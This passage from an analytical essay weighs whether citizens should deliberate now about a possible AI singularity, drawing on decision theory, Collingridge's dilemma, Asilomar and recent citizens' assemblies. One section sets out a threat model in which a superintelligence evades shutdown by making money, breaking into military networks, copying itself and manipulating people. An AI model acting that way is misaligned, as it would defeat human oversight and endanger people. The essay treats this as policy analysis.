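Price considers the objection that his principle would prohibit almost anything if someone claimed a large enough disaster. He concedes that this is reasonable and says the answer must rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. But he thinks the objection has little to do with AI, because the probabilities of disaster that experts claim are "very far from tiny". The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on *Pascal's mugging* supports him by defining a mugging as requiring a very small probability as well as very high stakes. According to the page, people misuse the term when they apply it to high stakes alone.

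This reply works for p, because someone who puts the chance of a singularity at 1% is not in Pascal's position. But an advocate of deliberation has to multiply the stakes by p × d, and d may be tiny even if p is not. The break-even figure of 1 in 160 million is about 16 times smaller than Price's figure for an accident on a flight. In Balfour's dialogue, Pascal is persuaded that buying the mugger a pint of beer has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future lives. The break-even figure is millions of times larger than that chance, but if the advocate counts those future lives too, it falls to 1 in 200 trillion, which is only five times larger.

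An argument is not a Pascal's mugging just because it relies on a small probability. The topic page compares work on existential risk with voting. A single vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but people know how votes produce a result and can estimate the chance from polls and the size of the electorate. Pascal has no such basis for his estimate of one in a quadrillion. He picks a number that sounds small enough to dismiss the mugger, who then chooses stakes large enough to outweigh it.

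An advocate who says, without evidence, that d must surely exceed 6 in 10 million is treating her audience as the mugger treats Pascal. The required number is so small that rejecting it sounds arrogant. Yet the same argument would justify spending $50 million on a song contest about superintelligence, since that too might inspire someone who later makes the difference. Wilkinson used the experiment with jurors to cast doubt on the intuition against fanaticism. The experiment is equally good reason to doubt anyone's feeling that d is large enough, because people who treat 1 in 100 and 1 in a million alike cannot tell by intuition whether d is 6 in 10 million or 6 in 10 billion.

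Price's advice to rely on experts doesn't solve this problem. AI researchers may know a good deal about p, but d depends on whether public discussion changes what companies and governments do, and whether the change is for the better. Those are political questions, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

The case for deliberation is much stronger if d is large enough for someone to find evidence of it. If d were 1 in 1,000, the programme in the example would have an expected benefit of $80 billion, or 1,600 times its cost, and would do better than bednets even without counting future lives. Its chance of making the difference would be 1 in 100,000, the same as the risk that NASA's managers said they were aiming for, and few people would call an engineer fanatical for worrying about a risk that small.

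## Whether deliberation should start now or wait

Someone can agree that the public should eventually discuss a singularity and still think it is too early to start. Most people would accept waiting if the event were three hundred years away, but few would if it were three years away. Since nobody knows the date, premise 4 depends on what people would learn by waiting and how much they could still change once they had learned it.

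### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a young technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time they know the effects, control has become expensive and slow. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". One of his examples was the car, whose makers could easily have changed its design in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

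Taken literally, the dilemma implies that there is never a right time to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests it against forty years of experience with environmental and safety risks and concludes that the problem is real but does not make regulation impossible. Regulators usually act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, and then catch up. The article cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed 23,600 Americans in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls had tightened. Catching up worked in such cases because the pollutants were familiar, though the technologies were sometimes new, and because the environment was resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime.

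Engineers in nuclear power and civil aviation could not predict every path to a disaster. These industries succeeded because they built in several layers of protection, and because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems and learned from minor failures. Advanced AI also comes from a few organisations, which should make it easier to supervise, but it is less clear that minor failures would teach them much about an intelligence explosion.

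According to the article, risks are hardest to manage when the mechanism is new, when the outcome depends heavily on how people respond, or when the technology is a broad capability with no clear boundary. A singularity would combine all three. It could also be so sudden and irreversible that societies could not catch up, so the good record with air pollution is weak evidence that they can safely wait.

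Collingridge thought societies should respond to the dilemma by keeping several options open and preferring decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than by trying to predict the future better. Many writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, as Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, which describes the data centres behind the most advanced AI rather well. He also wanted public debate about a technology to continue for as long as it was in use.

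On this view, the case for deliberating now depends only on whether anyone is already making choices that would be hard to undo, not on knowing whether a singularity is coming. Deliberation itself is easy to undo, since a panel that finds nothing to worry about can disband.

Collingridge also described how acting on a forecast can make it come true. Energy planners who expected demand to grow built extra power stations to be safe. Consumers then used more energy because it was plentiful, which seemed to prove the planners right. Something similar could happen with AI if each developer hurried towards superintelligence because it expected the others to get there anyway. Early public discussion might weaken that expectation if citizens questioned it, but would strengthen it if they took a singularity for granted.

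### What waiting can buy

Economists have a precise account of when waiting is better than acting now. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published it in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates it simply. In this version, the owner of a piece of wild land can build on it now, which is irreversible, or leave it wild and decide again later. By then, the owner will know how much the land is worth built on and how much it is worth left wild.

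Let W be the later value of the land if it is wild and D its later value if someone has built on it. An owner who will learn these values before choosing can expect E[max(W, D)], the average of whichever turns out to be better. An owner who has to choose on today's information gets only max(E[W], E[D]), the better of the two averages. The difference is the option value:

E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]).

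Option value is never negative. Suppose that building is worth D = 60 and that keeping the land wild is worth W, which is equally likely to be 100 or 0. An owner who had to decide today would build, because 60 is more than the average of 50. If she waits until she learns W, she will keep the land wild if W is 100 and build if it is 0, for an average of 80. The option value is the difference of 20, so she should build now only if starting early earns her more than 20 in the meantime.

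Fisher stresses that postponement has this value only because the owner learns by waiting. If she would learn nothing, the option value is zero. People would learn something about a singularity by waiting, since each year brings new evidence on how far AI speeds up its own improvement, but they can find out what citizens want from such machines only by asking them.

*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) distinguishes irreversible spending, which is a reason to wait, from irreversible environmental damage, which is a reason to act early. A power company that has installed expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the pollution proves harmless. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and a lost ecosystem may never return. Both considerations matter more when people are more uncertain now and expect to learn faster.

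Irreversible damage does not always outweigh irrecoverable costs. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best environmental policy more than irreversible damage does. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Cass Sunstein recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later, but he adds that every course of action may carry irreversible harms.

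These points support deliberation much more than they support restriction. A ban on some kinds of AI research could delay medical progress by years and be politically hard to lift, so there is a strong case for learning more before imposing one. Discussion takes some money and attention, while the effects of a badly handled singularity might be permanent. Deliberation also resembles the option Sunstein describes, because it could leave people better prepared to act without committing them to anything. Its main irreversible harm would be fear that persisted after the reasons for it had gone.

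### How much warning is enough?

Some invented numbers show how much depends on warning. Suppose that a singularity has a 5% chance of happening. Preparation, meaning public deliberation and the measures that come out of it, costs 10 units. It is worth 1,000 units if a singularity comes and nothing otherwise. Starting now has an expected net value of

0.05 × 1,000 − 10 = 40.

Someone who waits pays for preparation only if she sees a singularity coming. Let q be the chance that, if one is coming, the warning arrives early enough for her to prepare fully. Waiting is then worth

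0.05 × q × (1,000 − 10) = 49.5q.

If a warning is certain, waiting is better by 9.5 units, because it avoids preparing for something that will probably never happen. Starting now is better if q, the probability of a warning, is below about 0.81.

This comparison assumes that people who start early prepare as well as those who wait and know more, but Collingridge's dilemma suggests that they won't. If early preparation is only half as useful, starting now is worth 0.05 × 500 − 10 = 15, and it is better than waiting only if q is below about 0.30. The table shows how much this threshold changes when one of the other assumptions does.

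| Assumption | Starting now wins if q is below (early preparation fully useful) | Starting now wins if q is below (early preparation half as useful) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| A singularity has a 20% chance | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| A singularity has a 2% chance | 0.51 | Never wins |
| Preparation costs 1 unit | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Cutting the cost of deliberation to a tenth raises the threshold from 0.81 to 0.98, but halving its usefulness lowers the threshold to 0.30. Advocates of starting now therefore gain more by showing that early discussion would be useful than by showing that it would be cheap.

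The example is unfair to an early start in one way, because it treats the choice as final. People who discuss a singularity today can discuss it again when they know more. Suppose that early preparation secures half of the 1,000 units, and that a second round, for another 10 units, secures the rest if a warning comes in time. Starting now is then worth

15 + 0.05 × q × (500 − 10) = 15 + 24.5q,

which is better than waiting if q is below 0.60.

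A small early effort may also be better than either full preparation or none. Suppose that q is 0.60, so that waiting is worth 29.7. If people spent 1 unit now on agreeing what signs to look for and who should respond to them, and this raised q to 0.90, the result would be worth 44.55 − 1 = 43.55. That is more than the 40 from preparing fully at once, even assuming that early preparation is fully useful. Whether so small an effort could raise q that much is an empirical question, but the calculation shows why the scale of preparation matters as much as its timing.

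### Later chances to intervene

Some critics think that q is high because humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one." Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the argument in more detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Their subject is human extinction, which is only one possible result of a singularity.

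Richards and colleagues mainly argue that AI depends on people for energy, chips and cables, so a superintelligence that killed everyone would destroy its own means of support. Before it could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data-centre construction. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. They could also refuse to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction. Richards and colleagues conclude that people will know in advance if the danger is becoming credible, which amounts to saying that q is close to 1.

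Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. They list five checkpoints:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligence
- keeping control of the resources it needs
- deciding whether to automate the whole economy
- denying it access to weapons of mass destruction
- switching it off if it becomes a threat

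If people can intervene at any of these, the argument runs, they can prevent the disaster.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that only the first looks promising. The other four come after a superintelligence exists, and by definition it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It might earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, or copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This is a strong reply to the idea that people could simply switch it off, but a weaker one to the point about resources, because a machine with plenty of money would still need people to dig the mines and build the factories. Richards and colleagues anticipated the objection that it could manipulate people into doing this, and they recommend work against present-day scams and misinformation. That work is worth doing, but defences against today's swindlers might not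 stop a machine that is much better at deception.

The first checkpoint would also be difficult, because people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and cooperate in not building it. Swoboda and colleagues note that AI models have shown abilities their developers did not predict, that researchers still understand little about how the models work, and that competitive pressure gives companies a reason to play down the danger.

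The number of checkpoints offers limited reassurance because a single mistake, such as believing that unsafe systems are safe, could make people miss all five. If people had an even and independent chance of acting at each checkpoint, they would miss all five only once in 32 times. But if there were a 30% chance of such a mistake, q could not be higher than 0.70, however many checkpoints there were. A q of 0.70 is low enough to favour starting now if early preparation is fully useful, but not if it is only half as useful.

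A fast intelligence explosion would reduce q further. If AI research sped up tenfold, a year-long citizens' assembly would span as much progress as ten years at the present rate. Physical industry might still change slowly, as Richards and colleagues expect, leaving people time to respond even after software had advanced rapidly.

Even someone who trusts the checkpoints has a reason to want some early discussion. A checkpoint is useful only if people have decided what to look for and who has the authority to stop work, and it is better to decide this before a company is waiting to proceed. Richards and colleagues themselves think people should forecast near-term AI developments and deliberate about the possible harms. They object to planning for the distant future because the unknowns multiply so quickly. AI companies report that their systems already do some of the companies' research, so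 the automation of AI research is now a near-term development, whatever one thinks of superintelligence.

### Two meetings at Asilomar

Two meetings at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, are useful precedents for discussing a technology before its dangers are clear. The 1975 meeting ended a voluntary pause on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Paul Berg and other leading biologists had called for the pause soon after the first successful experiments. They acted at the stage when Collingridge thought a technology was easy to change. Few laboratories did the work, and no large industry depended on it. The scientists could also define exactly which experiments to postpone, and they had a good chance of learning whether those experiments were safe.

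Hansson complains that doubts settled decades ago still have a "ghost life" in the ethical literature. That is a fair warning about early alarm, but it doesn't show that the meeting caused the lasting fear, or that the fear would have been weaker if scientists had waited until genetically modified crops were on sale.

His other example, the lifetime bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men, suggests a remedy. Quite a few countries have replaced the ban with a twelve-month waiting period, and there have been moves to reduce it to three months. Precautions are easier to withdraw if people agree in advance when to review them. Hansson also quotes the bioethicist Ari Schick, who fears that speculative ethics can become a "self-perpetuating program" that continues regardless of what scientists find. Organisers of an early discussion about a singularity could guard against this by naming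 the evidence that would lead them to end it.

The other meeting, in February 2009, was about AI. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up a panel of researchers in 2008 to consider the long-term future of the field. In its interim report, which Horvitz and the computer scientist Bart Selman published in August 2009, the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and a coming singularity, but recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

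The panel shows that people can doubt a singularity and still think the subject deserves study. It is a weaker precedent for public deliberation, because its members were specialists and one of their concerns was to reassure outsiders. They also had nothing comparable to the DNA experiments to postpone. In 2009 nobody could have measured how much AI contributed to AI research, because it contributed so little. A large public programme then would have had little evidence to discuss, and postponing it probably did little harm. The case for waiting is weaker now, because participants would have evidence to examine and decisions to influence.

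### Decisions already under way

Swoboda and colleagues were pessimistic about cooperation partly because no leading laboratory had joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for in 2023. In 2026, however, after incidents involving its AI agents, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In late September, the Associated Press reported a further pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident it had additional safeguards.

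On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the proposal on evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

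Governments have also acted. On 25 September, the United States announced two arrangements with China, a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In early October, Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

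None of this shows that a singularity is near. The companies paused because of what their existing systems had done, and governments can use the word "superintelligence" without evidence that anyone will build it. The pauses do show that companies sometimes act on a warning, which is a reason to think q is higher than the experience of 2023 suggested. But OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong, and a pause by one company doesn't stop its competitors. If the first clear warning of an intelligence explosion came as late as these warnings did, there might be no time to act on it.

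Companies and governments are already choosing who will inspect advanced AI and whether anyone should slow it down, which weakens the claim that it is too early for discussion. These arrangements are still easy to change because they are new and mostly voluntary. In a few years, auditors, officials and companies may have built their work around them. Citizens who had waited for proof that a singularity was coming would then find the arrangements slow and expensive to change, as Collingridge described.

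Premise 4 is therefore reasonable if it calls only for a modest start that people can review and expand as they learn more. The case for a large programme now is much weaker, because it requires more confidence that early deliberation would be useful. A modest start could be a meeting of experts, like the Asilomar meetings of 1975 and 2009.

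## Whether the public should take part, and what its deliberation can achieve

Both Asilomar meetings were for specialists. Premise 5 is that other citizens should also take part in discussing a singularity, and premise 3 is that the discussion could improve the outcome if one occurred. Each premise needs its own support, because people might be entitled to take part even if their participation changed nothing, and a few specialists might achieve more than an assembly of ordinary citizens.

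### Deliberation, polls and campaigns

Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a collective decision is legitimate if people reach it by exchanging reasons. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces this view mainly to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted the "unforced force of the better argument" to prevail over coercion and bargaining power. Participants therefore have to learn about the question, listen to people who disagree with them and have time to change their minds. Pollsters, by contrast, ask for answers on the spot, campaigners seek support for a position they already hold, and journalists can inform their readers but don't bring them together to reach a judgement.

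Organisers usually choose between two formats. In a citizens' assembly (some call it a panel or jury), people drawn by lot hear from experts over several days and then agree on recommendations. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. Participants don't have to agree, because the aim is to find out what people think once they are informed. DemNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* says over 1,000 deliberative assemblies have been held worldwide, and describes them as slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale.

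Some exercises fall between a poll and an assembly. Every other month, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, uses software to ask people around the world for their views on AI and the reasons behind them. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. No assembly has that reach, but assembly members can question an expert for an hour or argue over lunch.

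### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public appeal about superintelligence came from a campaign by the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it would be built safely and kept under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers objected that companies were pursuing a dangerous technology without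 "broad public consent".

The statement would give the public a veto over superintelligence, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether the public had agreed. A referendum, a vote in parliament, a citizens' assembly and a poll might give different answers. The statement would also require public approval for superintelligence but not for the ban. Signatures can't establish what the public wants, because signatories select themselves.

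The institute also had polling in which 64% of respondents agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A comment on the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a summary of the results that describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development". If the questionnaire used similar words, it is unsurprising that few people chose that answer.

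The 64% figure also doesn't show how many respondents had thought about superhuman AI before the poll, what they would accept as proof of safety, or whether they would still want to wait if waiting delayed a cure for cancer by ten years. A pollster could ask about each of these, but people who had only just heard of the subject would be guessing.

Later surveys are mostly about AI in general. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation but agree on little about what that regulation should do or whom to trust with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and that anxiety about AI also rose. These findings are consistent with the 64%, since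 someone can find a translation app useful and still not want anyone to build a superintelligence.

### Who is entitled to a say

Many advocates of public participation argue that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, gives the example of OpenAI, which rehired Sam Altman as chief executive after its independent board removed him. She takes this as a sign that a few executives have the final say in decisions that affect billions of people.

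Being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it, however. A bakery's customers may suffer when it closes, but they have no right to vote on the closure. People have a stronger claim when a decision has grave effects that they can't avoid, as they could not avoid a singularity. This claim weakens as a singularity becomes less probable, because a small chance of being affected gives someone less of a claim than having a house in the path of a new road. But even a failed attempt to build superintelligence affects people, since its data centres still take land and electricity.

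A different argument relies on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission to perform a risky operation, even one that will probably succeed. Similarly, a company that exposes everyone to a risk of disaster should need some form of permission from them. It can't need permission from each person, because one refusal among eight billion would then block the project, and the same standard would let one person block a new power station or vaccination programme. The consent would have to be collective, which usually means a decision by a body that people can vote out of office.

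People also often impose small risks on each other without asking, for example by driving. The argument from consent therefore depends on how large the risk is. Suppose a singularity has a 1% chance of happening and a 50% chance of being disastrous if it does. Each person then faces a risk of 1 in 200, which is 50,000 times Price's rough figure for a serious accident on a commercial flight. If the chance of a singularity were instead one in a million, the risk would be only five times Price's figure. Someone who believed the lower estimate could reasonably put it among the risks that people accept without being asked, though air passengers do consent to their risk by choosing to board.

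The argument from values depends least on probability. An engineer may know better than other people whether a machine can design its successor, but not whether it would be good for humanity to have successors wiser than itself, or how much danger is worth accepting for a cure for every disease. These questions are about what people want, and specialists have no special authority on them, whether the chance of a singularity is 50% or one in a million.

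The argument from values establishes who should answer such questions, but not that anyone needs to ask them now. Most questions about what people want can wait. Whether superintelligence would be desirable is harder to put off, because many leading AI companies say they aim to build it within the coming decade. They may fail, but by trying they have already taken a position on that question.

### What panels on AI have discussed

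Zhang and her colleagues ran the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, the country's first national assembly of its kind. Forty randomly selected residents of 21 states met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists. They discussed AI systems that used people's browsing histories, health records, faces and administrative data. Most participants wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm.

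A larger exercise took place in November 2025, when 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes it as a collaboration with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. In discussion they became open to such uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. The same month, the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* project brought together forty randomly selected people from French-speaking Switzerland. Their twenty proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control.

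None of these exercises had superintelligence as its stated subject, and no title on the Stanford lab's list of its AI deliberations mentions it. The companies that worked with the lab had more reason to ask what people thought of their products than whether people wanted a superintelligence at all.

The topic does come up in smaller settings, such as the group discussion recorded in Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, where a participant named Nitin asks for some means of prevention before AI becomes superintelligent. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for something larger, an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

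There is therefore no direct evidence of how randomly chosen citizens would handle the subject. Evidence from other panels on AI is still useful, because the main objections to including the public concern learning, framing and influence, which matter on any topic.

### Can citizens learn enough?

Most people know little about how AI works, and the question of a singularity also involves disputes about returns to research and the philosophy of mind. Zhang replies that participants in her assembly learned. At the end, nearly all said they were informed enough to tell someone what AI is and what it does. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since people can feel informed when they aren't, and explaining what AI is takes much less knowledge than judging whether it could design its own successors.

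A less encouraging case is the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds, the digital environments that companies were then promoting as the "metaverse". Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that a participant asked for a definition of the metaverse during the last session, while participants were completing their recommendations. Landemore has argued in earlier work that a diverse group can outperform a smaller group of experts, but Anthis and colleagues cite work by Benson suggesting that the benefit of diversity diminishes as problems become larger and more complex, and a possible singularity is among the largest and most complex.

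Citizens and specialists should take on different questions. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, recommends asking which questions assemblies are especially suited to, rather than relying on a general belief in deliberation. On a singularity, citizens can compare goals, decide which dangers are worth accepting for which benefits, and say whom they would trust to stop a project. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe citizen juries on AI as a way for non-experts to work through such trade-offs. Citizens should not try to estimate the probability of a singularity, on which specialists themselves disagree widely.

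The division is not clean, because what people want depends partly on what they think will happen. A woman who would accept a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a cure for Alzheimer's disease might refuse a 5% chance. An assembly could therefore ask its members what they would accept at several probabilities, and specialists and politicians could use the answers as the evidence changed.

### Who frames the question?

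Organisers choose the experts, the reading material and the opening question, and can steer the result with each choice. The 2023 panel on virtual worlds is a useful warning because its subject, like a singularity, was a technology with an unknown future. According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers treated investment in virtual worlds as inevitable and asked participants only how to support and guide it. On the second day, participants made magazine collages of European virtual worlds in 2050, and these visions became the basis for the final recommendations. An improvisational theatre troupe gave comic answers alongside the experts' answers. Later the organisers showed a promotional film by the car maker Renault and offered no critical view of it.

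Nordmann's complaint about "if and then" applies closely to this panel, which began with a possible world and moved straight to what Europe should do in it. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation. The organisers did not ask whether the technology would matter at all, which might have been the most useful question, given that much of the enthusiasm for the metaverse has since faded.

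The consultancy that ran that panel, Missions Publiques, also helped to run one on AI for the Belgian government in 2024. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) explains how the organisers chose the members. They sent invitations to 16,200 addresses and received 1,170 enrolments, about 7%. From these they selected sixty people who varied in age, region and education, paid them €320 each and brought them together for three weekends. Only three dropped out. The members rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5 before and after the panel:

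| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence. | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me. | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment. | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life. | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| AI has many useful applications. | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The members became more trusting and less worried, which counts against the fear that discussing AI makes people panic. But Petit and Oleart report that the organisers thought participants were too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the choice of experts for the last one to restore the balance. More than forty experts took part, but Petit and Oleart noticed no trade unions or critical groups working on data rights. The organisers surveyed only the panel, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from learning, from the choice of speakers, or from spending three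 weekends with the subject.

The score for employment is particularly odd. After the panel, members mostly disagreed that AI threatens employment, yet they approved a text with a warning that many professions are under threat and a forecast that 7% of jobs will disappear. Perhaps they thought good policy would prevent the harm, or perhaps they interpreted the statement in different ways.

Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used citizens to lend legitimacy to a policy that large technology companies had already influenced. The panel was less compliant than this suggests, since its text describes AI monopolies as a possible danger to democracy and mentions a robot tax. However, the organisers asked how AI should develop, which gave members little opportunity to argue that some kinds of AI should not be developed at all.

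Better design can reduce the problem. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, and that the organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. A control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the discussion, but these groups were small. On a question that divides people evenly, the national groups would have to differ by about 9 percentage points, and the Colorado groups by about 18, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

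Zhang wants public science funders to pay for assemblies so that the assemblies don't depend on companies. An organiser of deliberation on the singularity could also run two panels, one briefed by someone who expects an intelligence explosion and the other by a sceptic such as Thorstad. If both panels reached similar conclusions, it would be hard to dismiss either result as a product of the framing. If their conclusions differed, the organiser would know to give little weight to a single panel.

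### Himmelreich's case against more participation

Some critics think even a well-designed process would be a mistake. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call to involve more people more closely in more decisions about AI, from development and design to deployment. He thinks the call rests on weak grounds, and he has doubts about adding another layer of government bureaucracy. A sceptic may also wonder what sixty people chosen by lot could add to the legislatures, regulators and courts that democracies already have.

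In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible at first but that they consider misconceived. They also note that people disagree about what "democratising AI" means. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises a blog post by Elizabeth Seger, who lists four meanings: making AI easier to use, letting more people develop it, spreading its benefits, and giving more people a part in governing it. Someone could want the public to help decide whether companies should pursue superintelligence without wanting everyone to be able to build one.

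Himmelreich is therefore objecting to something much broader than premise 5. A few discussions about one momentous question would leave the decision to legislatures and would not involve the public in every design choice. His objection is stronger against a permanent system of panels, since each panel takes money and officials' time, and people soon tire of being consulted.

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to citizens' assemblies for nearly the opposite reason, that they include too few people. Petit and Oleart quote her remark that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." If an assembly decides, everyone else has to defer to people they didn't choose and whose discussions they didn't hear, so it can't give the collective consent that a risky project would need. But it can publish its reasons before a parliament votes, so that people who never attended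 can judge them.

Software may allow more people to take part. Anthis and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, had 746 people help to divide an AI safety budget using three methods. Participants joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and then speak on their behalf, and gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. The agents that spoke for participants closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

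However, participants changed their own views more when they took part directly. If deliberation is meant to help citizens think a question through, they lose part of that benefit when an agent discusses it for them. The agents also reproduced an old problem of human meetings. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, an agent had more influence when it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative.

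### Hype and races

Talk about superintelligence might also create the situation the speakers hope to avoid. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race between states is dangerous even if no state is racing. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to cut corners on safety, and its officials will find it harder to discuss the dangers with their supposed rivals.

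The Belgian panel shows that deliberation does not automatically protect people from this way of thinking. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers described Europe as "lagging behind" the United States and China, and that the panel's vision prioritised making the EU a leader in a global AI race. The panel also asked the EU to take the initiative on global agreements, so its members evidently saw room for cooperation too.

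But much of the hype comes from elsewhere. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in late 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". His company has a commercial interest in people believing this, but he also warned of a loss of control and urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a ban on superintelligence. An executive's post can therefore provoke both excitement and demands for restriction.

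Executives and politicians would go on making such claims even if citizens stayed silent. A panel at least lets people ask what evidence supports the claims and who would gain if people believed them. The publicity around a panel is a greater danger than the panel itself, because a headline such as "Citizens prepare for superintelligence" would reach far more people than the panel's doubts. Organisers can reduce this risk by announcing disagreements as prominently as conclusions.

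### What deliberation has changed

Even a fair and well-informed panel supports premise 3 only if someone with power acts differently because of it. There is little evidence so far of panels having that effect. The Belgian panel began more than two months after negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act, too late to influence that agreement. In the press release *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, the organisers acknowledged that the citizens' concerns differed somewhat from the content of the Act. They had hoped to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for the next five years, but they described the result as a message to society and not only to politicians. The panel's members were surprised at how little interest the Belgian media had shown.

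The panel on virtual worlds made recommendations largely in line with what the Commission was already doing. This agreement can't show that the panel had influence, because the policy might have been the same without it. Better evidence would be a case in which officials or companies did something they had not planned and gave the citizens' recommendation as their reason.

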